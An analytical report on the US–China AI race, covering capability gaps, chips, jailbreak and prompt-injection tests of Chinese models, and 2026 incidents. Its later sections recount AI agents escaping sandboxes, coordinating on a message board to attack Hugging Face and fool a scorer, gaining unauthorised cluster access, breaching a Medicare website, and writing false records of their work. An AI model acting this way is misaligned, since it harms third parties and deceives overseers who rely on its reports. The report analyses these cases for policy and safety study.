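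A few weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure could mislead even if it is accurate. A gap in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the test is, so an average that includes enough easy tests can understate a large lead. In CAISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2 was less than one point behind Mythos Preview on one set of school mathematics problems, because both models solved nearly all of them, but it was 38 points behind on PortBench.

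A lag in months has a different weakness, because it measures only past progress. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that an American model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already had 60, and the lag doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to reach that score. The true delay could be much longer than the measured lag after a sudden American advance, or shorter if the follower has found a faster method.

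Outsiders also can't test models that companies don't release. Epoch AI thinks this makes its estimate of the US lead too low, because leading American labs don't always release their best systems. If Chinese firms are now holding back their best models as well, as Anthropic believes, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

### The lead in compute

The American lead in compute is much wider than the lead in models. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Spending is only a proxy for compute, since the totals include buildings and other equipment, and Chinese firms can use chips that someone else bought. But adjusting for these factors would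 not close the gap.

A large lead in compute hasn't produced an equally large lead in models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. CAISI found the two models about equal, though GPT-5 came out eight months earlier.

It did so partly through better engineering. Chan describes how Chinese firms, short of chips, have put unusual effort into efficiency. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store numbers less precisely to save memory. American firms use these techniques too, but Chinese firms have less choice about using them.

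Compute may matter more later. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country that can run the most of them may pull ahead faster than today's benchmarks suggest.

How long the compute lead lasts depends on China's progress in making its own chips. According to Chan, Chinese chips made up almost 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned 500,000. These chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's best, so they add less computing power than the same number of those would. China's main difficulty is manufacturing. Its factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they expose each layer several times on older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built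 a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has added as much capacity as the whole US grid has. American AI firms already complain of power shortages. If these get worse, some American chips could sit idle, while China would have spare power but too few good chips.

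### What shrinks a lead and what preserves it

Distillation shrinks a lead, though observers disagree about how much. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reported. Several Chinese firms deny that their progress depends on distillation. Chan thinks the campaigns are serious but don't fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published advances of their own.

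American firms can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the intermediate reasoning their models produce. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with such restrictions. If the lag grows sharply over the next few Chinese releases, distillation probably contributed more to Chinese progress than Chan supposes, though tighter chip rules could also be the cause.

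Smuggled and rented chips reduce the effect of export controls. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on data centres that rent compute to Chinese customers. Since then, data centres in Asia have had unused capacity, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. These press reports cover only a few months, but they suggest that renting had weakened the controls.

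A rival could erase a lead in models overnight by stealing a model's weights. It would then have the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imperfect copy. But it would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to build the next one.

Published research spreads more slowly and in every direction. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the computation and memory its models need, and Z.ai adopted it. American researchers can read the same papers. Chan says American companies have become less willing to share their most advanced findings, which protects their lead but leaves university researchers with less to work from.

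Money helps preserve a lead. American firms earn more from their models than Chinese firms do and can raise far more capital, so they can buy more chips and train larger models. Export controls strengthen this advantage by limiting what Chinese firms can buy even when they have the money.

The most disputed of these questions is whether to sell chips to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Jensen Huang's argument for selling the H20, that the United States is better off if China depends on American designs, also applies to the H200. The argument against selling is that compute is what Chinese labs most lack. The H200 is also far from obsolete, since CAISI used it, alongside newer chips, to run GLM-5.2.

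Chan finds that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing into a national effort to build its own chip industry, which may make China stronger later. The right policy therefore depends partly on when the dangerous period comes. The chips Chinese labs can get now matter most if superintelligence arrives within three years, but a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry becomes a greater concern if it takes fifteen. Selling chips to China may do little to prevent that industry, though, because Beijing has already decided to build it. China's fifteenth five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

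### Is China racing for AGI?

A small gap between two countries' models doesn't prove that both governments are racing for the same thing. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to decisive strategic advantage is a fiction. That claim depends on what China is trying to build.

China's published policies give him considerable support. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy. The government's AI+ Initiative promotes AI use in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and public services. The 15th Five-Year Plan gives priority to robots and other machines that act in the physical world, which are also a key target of a new $138 billion national investment fund. If Beijing believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, it would probably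 concentrate its scarce chips on that goal instead of spreading AI among factories, hospitals and schools.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, even though the Chinese government has no programme to do so. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese companies whose models come closest to the American frontier. American companies also began pursuing AGI without a government programme.

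Chinese officials also talk about very powerful AI, often as a danger. The Korea Times reports their warnings about threats to security and governance, and Beijing has agreed to discuss superintelligence with Washington. This makes it harder to argue that China's leaders dismiss the idea as science fiction, but it isn't evidence that they have a programme to build superintelligence. They could take it seriously because they fear someone else will get it.

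Supporters of the leadership argument can reply that intentions change quickly. A government that prefers useful robots today could decide next year that it needs AGI, especially after an American breakthrough. Chan's account gives this reply some support, because he attributes China's focus on efficiency and practical uses partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If that shortage is what keeps China from racing, China might start once it has more of both.

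But capacity changes more slowly than intentions. A Chinese crash programme would need enormous numbers of chips that China can't yet make, and data centres that would be hard to hide. That should give the United States some warning, though less each year as Chinese chip production grows. The chip programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, is therefore the part of Chinese policy that most resembles a race. Its purpose is self-sufficiency, but it would also make a later push for AGI possible.

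People often cite evidence about robots, power stations or downloads as proof that China is winning. Qian argues that many of these claims have little to do with frontier AI, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. A country can install more robots than any other and still be months behind in the models that might lead to superintelligence. Qian thinks the American fear is largely psychological, so it would persist even if the US lead grew.

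Andreessen's and Trump's versions of the leadership argument are weakened most if China isn't racing for AGI, because they depend on China wanting dominance and plausibly being able to reach it from several months behind with far less compute. The argument that a lead provides time depends on much less. Whatever Beijing's plans are, American firms will feel pressure to hurry as long as Chinese companies are close enough to take their customers or their place at the frontier, which they are at four to eight months behind.

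## Judge how far a US lead prevents misuse by China and others

The leadership argument is strongest on misuse by the Chinese government. According to Anthropic, that government already uses AI to censor speech, control ethnic minorities and break into foreign networks, so the danger doesn't depend on a forecast that AI systems will turn against their developers. It is harder to say how much of this misuse an American lead of some months would prevent, or how much it would limit misuse by criminals, terrorists and the Americans who hold the lead.

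### What China's rulers could do with frontier AI

A police state can record every phone call cheaply, but it needs people to listen to the recordings, decide which speakers are threats and arrest them. Those people must be paid, and in a crisis some of them may refuse orders. An AI system that reads every message and picks out the few that matter would replace the listeners, and armed drones might one day replace soldiers. A ruler who no longer needs thousands of people to cooperate has less reason to care what they think.

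Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the western region where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. China has exported these technologies to other autocracies. Anthropic expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

A US lead in models would do little to prevent such repression, since China built the Xinjiang system without frontier models. Export controls on chips might do more to restrain repression inside China, because reading the messages of more than a billion people would take an enormous amount of compute with any model.

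In military affairs the lead matters more. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. Anthropic reports that the PLA is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber attacks. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, adds that China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion" channels commercial advances to the armed forces. Anthropic thinks a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination could be deployed within weeks. If so, a longer American lead would leave Chinese forces with noticeably worse software than their opponents.

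But Chhabra also told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, and that it can build over 200 times as many ships. He was urging the United States to adopt AI faster, but his figures suggest that a country could lead in AI models and still lose a war to one that manufactures more. Similarly, in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, but Beijing gains ground by putting them to use sooner.

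The argument is strongest for cyber attacks, where being first is an advantage in itself, because a hacker who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about can exploit it until somebody fixes it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If a Chinese company had built the model first, Chinese intelligence could have been alone in knowing about those flaws. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, compared his country to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts an automatic Gatling gun. He apparently saw the model as an American weapon, and it could be used as one.

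### How defenders used the head start

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, so they could repair it first. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches.

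Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects with Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as severe as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 severe flaws, and they had patched 75, or about one in seven.

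Part of the shortfall was due to timing, since many of the reports were recent and a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But it concedes there is a real bottleneck, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In a later announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

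The value of a US lead depends on how quickly software flaws are fixed. By convention, whoever discovers a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, and users then have to install the fix. If a Chinese company catches up after four months, as Z.ai's own figures suggest it roughly did in writing exploits, the 90-day wait takes up three quarters of the lead. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to CAISI, ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack from a vulnerable program and its patch.

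A lead too short to finish repairing software still helps. Suppose repairs take six months and a hostile government gets an equivalent model after four. The software is then exposed for two months instead of six. But the next model may find flaws that this one missed, and then repairs have to start again.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he agrees that the project is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding them than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic answers that publishing the details before the patches are in place would endanger users, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check its claims.

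CAISI's tests only partly settle the dispute, because they measure how well models exploit flaws, not how well they find them. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, scoring 57% on ExploitBench against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 66%, a gap too small to show which is better. CAISI had switched off some of both models' safeguards for these tests, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public with its safeguards on.

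The defenders' head start depended not only on China being behind, but also on Anthropic choosing to restrict its model and other American companies not selling an equally dangerous one without adequate protection. A national lead makes it easier for companies to show that restraint, but doesn't ensure that they will.

### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

Supporters of American leadership also argue that Chinese companies take less care over what their models will help people do. The best-known figures come from a September 2025 CAISI study that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The testers sent overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with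 94% of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%.

The study also tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When testers planted malicious instructions in an agent's work, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on leading American models. In these simulated tests, some agents sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords.

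The Commerce Secretary announced the study as proof that American AI "dominates". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that its measurements have "methodological limitations". One limitation is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. A criminal who downloads the model would also avoid those filters.

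Anthropic also cites an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, which found that the model failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic gives no figures from the assessment, so readers can't tell from its summary how large the difference was. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests for those four kinds of weapon. Laboratories may run tests without publishing them, so the count is a better measure of how open they are than of how careful they are.

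Newer test results are more mixed. In July 2026 CAISI sent Z.ai's GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyber attacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when testers gave it ten exploit-building tasks without spelling out a malicious purpose, it worked on all of them.

CAISI also asked the models sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models, and in greater detail. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it didn't measure how much they would help someone make a weapon. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports another evaluation in which GLM-5.2 trailed the American leaders by much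 more in safety than in capability.

In a joint test with Britain's AISI, CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

The tests support the claim that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than leading American ones, though the jailbreak result for GLM-5.2 suggests that the gap is now smaller than 94% to 8%. They provide little evidence about misuse by the Chinese state. Safeguards matter for people whom the developer does not want to serve, but a government with authority over a laboratory can ask for a version that refuses nothing, and refusal training would not prevent that.

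### Criminals and terrorists can use whatever is public

Criminals and terrorists can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model they download, so CAISI warns that its refusal tests measure only what a user can get by prompting. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, but those controls offer limited protection against a determined criminal.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly dangerous skills can become public. In the joint test, it completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The leading American models also ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 out of 41 exploit tasks, which Kimi K3 never managed. Although it was the weaker attacker, CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone gave it a way in. According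 to Forkast, Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after launching the model.

A longer American lead would delay the release of Chinese open-weight models, and the delay is worthwhile. If Chinese laboratories were two years behind American ones, criminals who rely on Chinese models would be two years behind too, unless someone else released a better one.

American companies also release open-weight models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find the worst an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack. They found that an attacker could train away its refusals without harming its abilities. They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open models from DeepSeek,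 Moonshot and Alibaba. The comparison helped persuade OpenAI to release the model, partly because another open model already performed about as well as the altered one.

Comparing a new model with the best open model makes sense for a single release, since a model adds little danger if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. It works less well for a series of releases. If every company may go slightly beyond the best open model, a dozen small steps can lead to a model that none of them would have published at the start. Supporters of American leadership can fairly reply that Chinese releases keep moving the baseline, but comparable American releases would move it just as far.

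*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a careful approach to releasing open-weight models, says the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. It also points out that the most downloaded open models vary about 400-fold in size, so most of the concern should fall on a few very capable ones. Those are also harder to run. CAISI used advanced data-centre chips for GLM-5.2, and a lone attacker would probably have to rent similar ones.

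Closed American models can be misused too. In the 2025 study they still complied with some of the malicious requests, and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. A US lead makes such a failure worse, because the most dangerous model that criminals could jailbreak or spies could steal would be American. Distillation can also transfer some of an American model's skill to a Chinese model with weaker safeguards. For its lead to protect it, the US has to guard its own laboratories closely.

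The danger may soon extend beyond software, and Amodei believes biological risks could follow the cyber risks. A head start would be less useful against biological threats, because nobody can send out an overnight update against a new virus. Defenders would have to develop vaccines and tests and distribute them while the disease was spreading. Four months would be a very short time to prepare a health system for this, even though it might be enough to repair a browser.

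### Whether the winner would abuse its power

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, but he also worries about what they might do with the lead. He set out the risks of powerful AI in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. One remedy, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises it, is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button".

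An order to fire on a crowd currently passes through many people, and any of them can object, stall or call a reporter. If machines carry out the order, only the person who gives it has to be willing.

The usual reply, which resembles Condoleezza Rice's case for open societies, is that courts, voters and journalists can expose and stop abuses in the US, while China's leaders face no comparable checks. This is a good reason to prefer an American monopoly on the strongest AI to a Chinese one, if those are the only choices.

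However, these checks rely on people whose work AI might take over. A court has almost no police of its own, so its rulings bind a government only if officials obey them. Reporters who expose secret programmes usually depend on a troubled insider, and a programme run by AI has fewer such people. Elections are also slow, since Americans choose a president every four years, while Anthropic thinks an AI capability can move from the laboratory to the field in weeks.

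It also matters who holds the systems. If one company has a model far better than any other, the government may lack the expertise to supervise the company and may depend on it too heavily to punish it. If the government holds the model, officials could use it to monitor the legislators and journalists who are supposed to hold them to account. Chhabra urged Congress to keep several competing AI suppliers for the armed forces. He wanted to secure the best technology, but competition would also make it harder for one firm or official to control all of it.

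The US government and AI companies already work closely together. The Decoder reports that critics of Anthropic point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency ICE to track migrants. These ties show that the state can quickly make use of a company's technical lead. They don't show that any abuse of power has taken place, since a lawful contract is not in itself an abuse.

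Foreigners have even less protection, because American courts and elections mainly protect Americans. Amodei advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both ideas assume that the US government will choose its targets well, and people in a wrongly targeted country could not vote the president out.

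A lead of two years or more would give the best protection against misuse by Beijing, but it would also leave the fewest rivals able to resist an American government or company that abused that lead. If the lead were only a few months and several competing firms shared it, abuse would be harder to get away with, but China would soon have the same capabilities. Anyone who argues for an overwhelming lead should be able to say who in the United States could still refuse an unlawful order once machines carry out most orders.

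## Judge whether a US lead prevents loss of control

The main objection to relying on a US lead to prevent loss of control is that having an American developer does not make a misaligned AI system safe. If the system can keep its developers from correcting it, it makes no difference that they live in a democracy and meant well. In 2026, several American companies' systems took unauthorized actions, so the objection is no longer only theoretical.

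### The leader runs the risk first

A lead gives defenders time to secure their systems against misuse, but it also means the leader encounters each new misalignment failure first. A company six months behind can read the leader's incident reports, while the company that trains the most capable model in the world has no comparable models to learn from. It finds out how the model behaves by running it, often inside its own research network and without the safeguards it adds for customers.

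Some invented numbers show how much a US victory could achieve. Suppose an American developer would have a 10% chance of losing control of the first superintelligence, and a Chinese developer 15%. An American victory would lower the risk by a third, which is well worth having but leaves most of the danger in place. It achieves even this only if China never builds a superintelligence of its own. If China builds one some months later, the world runs both risks. Treating them as independent, the chance of losing control of at least one system is

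1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.15) = 23.5%.

A supporter of the leadership argument can fairly reply that the two risks are not independent. American developers could share their safety methods, or use their own superintelligence to contain a Chinese one that had gone wrong. Either would lower the figure, but the second works only if the American system is aligned, which is in doubt.

Things could also go wrong outside the US and China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

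### How training can reward the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind this risk, a model attempts a task many times and a scorer, usually automated, grades each attempt. Training then makes whatever earned high scores more likely. A scorer that checks only the result can't distinguish honest work from successful cheating, so training makes such cheating more likely too.

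OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a case the company found in its own training records. OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, such training might lead a model to pursue success at its current task, the kinds of action that worked before, and new capabilities that would make it more successful in general. The last of these matters most for loss of control, because more access, more computing power and freedom from interruption would help with almost any task, so even a system with an ordinary goal could resist being switched off.

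Testing may miss such goals, even when a model doesn't recognise the test, because testers look for the failures they have thought of. OpenAI had checked the isolated environments its agents worked in, but had not expected agents with separate tasks to find one another and cooperate.

How often training will go dangerously wrong is still disputed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right values for itself. This assumes that moral truths exist and that intelligence leads to them, which other philosophers dispute. Even if it did, a system could recognise those truths without acting on them.

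### What American systems did in 2026

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the barriers that were supposed to isolate them, reached the internet and set up a shared message board.

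OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, to examine what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

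The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing on the test. But they did obtain some private data from Hugging Face, and within days agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

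In June, a different OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did so after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, and retrieved both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

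Other companies had such cases too. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta also admitted that its AI had gone rogue. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

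### Badly built tests and misaligned systems

Some security experts saw no misalignment in the Hugging Face attack. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that the model "was doing what it was asked", as quoted in *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just…*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On this view, OpenAI told its agents to hack but didn't say clearly enough what they should leave alone.

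OpenAI ran the test badly. It gave agents impossible tasks, reduced their safeguards and did not turn on the monitoring it used on many other projects. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These were faults in how people set up and supervised the test, and a company could correct them without learning anything about a model's goals.

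But bad instructions don't explain all of the agents' behavior. To tell misalignment from a badly built test, it helps to ask whether a system took an action despite having information that it was outside its task. Some agents did. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and perhaps outside its scope. Another paused for the same reason, then went ahead when a fellow agent with no authority to give permission posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

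Agents also looked for ways to hide their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts examined contained at least one false record of what an agent had done, though all of these were small trials that were easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is less alarming than a plot against their developers, but it should still worry a company that relies on automated scorers to judge its models.

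The Medicare case is harder to blame on a hacking test, because research on medical spending doesn't require breaking into anything, though the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Anthropic's breaches are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model told to attack a practice target may just be following instructions when a faulty set-up connects it to a real company.

OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned in July, but in its technical report it calls the circumstances "an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

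These findings are reassuring about the products that customers use, but less so about new frontier models, because developers switch safeguards off to find out what those models can do. The findings also suggest that the outer controls had held back the behaviour without removing the model's tendency towards it. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, so these problems did not begin with ExploitGym.

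The incidents show that frontier American systems can act against their developers' wishes for days without the developers noticing. None of the incidents was a full loss of control. OpenAI stopped the test soon after its investigation began and had shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did not seek power for its own sake. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat.

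The public knows of fewer such cases at Chinese companies, but this is poor evidence that Chinese systems are safer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching the records of billions of agent runs. A company could miss similar cases by not searching, or find them and not disclose them. Chinese models have also lagged American ones in hacking skill, so they may have had fewer chances to cause such incidents. OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

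### Whether American developers take more care

Supporters of American leadership have three good replies. They say that American labs do more alignment work than Chinese ones, that China might take less care if it led, and that researchers need frontier models to study how those models fail.

Amodei combines the first two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns elsewhere in the essay that AI could escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei allows for both outcomes. The weaker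 part of his claim is that US companies are preventing these risks, since he wrote it about six weeks after his own company disclosed three breaches.

American companies put a lot of effort into the problem. OpenAI has been using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search for past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the share of its computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". Much of the early research on misalignment came from Western countries. Chinese companies publish far less about their safety testing. A Chinese company short of chips would also find a search on OpenAI's scale harder to run.

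However, spending and publications measure effort, and nobody has shown how much that effort improves safety. OpenAI, which reported these figures, also had the largest known failure. Its extra spending is partly a response to that failure, so it doesn't show how careful the company was while the agents were out of control.

If China led the race, its developers might well take less care. American companies are ahead now, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow at first, with developers in both countries hurrying. Chinese laboratories may also have fewer people who take the danger from misaligned superintelligence seriously. But if Beijing put its AI projects under one authority, it could reduce competition among Chinese companies and leave more time for safety work. Any prediction about whether it would use the time that way is a guess.

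The American government's interest in alignment has been uneven too. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence is properly aligned. They cite a report that its early 2025 plan to dismiss recently hired federal staff covered most government employees working on AI, including those working on safety. A comparison of the two countries should include this record as well as the research that American companies publish.

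The July incident supports the third reply. Models that were too weak or gave up too easily would not have formed a group of 1,200 agents, so nobody could have used them to study how agents in such a group influence one another. The investigators learned much from the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI let them read in full. OpenAI is using the results to train models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

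But this reply shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, and a national lead doesn't give them that access. American researchers outside OpenAI were no more able to examine those agents in July than Chinese researchers were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outsiders need: complete records, interviews with staff, tools to search the training data and permission to run the models themselves. The research also doesn't require anyone to be far ahead. A laboratory a few months behind could study many of the same failures in its own models after reading about them in the leader's reports.

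Each of these replies depends on what the leading developer does. An American company's nationality would not protect anyone if the company stopped its alignment research. If a Chinese company did more of that research than its American rivals, the same reasoning would favour a Chinese lead, at least for preventing loss of control.

Nationality can still be a useful indicator. Insurers charge young drivers more because age helps predict accidents, but accidents depend on how a person drives, so an insurer with someone's driving record relies less on their age. If little else is known about a developer, the fact that it is American may justify somewhat more confidence in it. The country matters less when there are test results, incident reports and evidence of how the company responds to warnings. Because the evidence comparing the two countries is thin, it can support a modest preference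 for an American leader, but not the belief that an American leader is safe.

### Whether an open society catches mistakes in time

Condoleezza Rice's version of the leadership argument assumes that American companies will make serious mistakes and relies on an open society to correct them, so such mistakes alone don't refute it. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 are a fair test of whether an open society does correct them.

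| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked | From 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened in the first incident, though it reported the incident quickly once it did. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking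 whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

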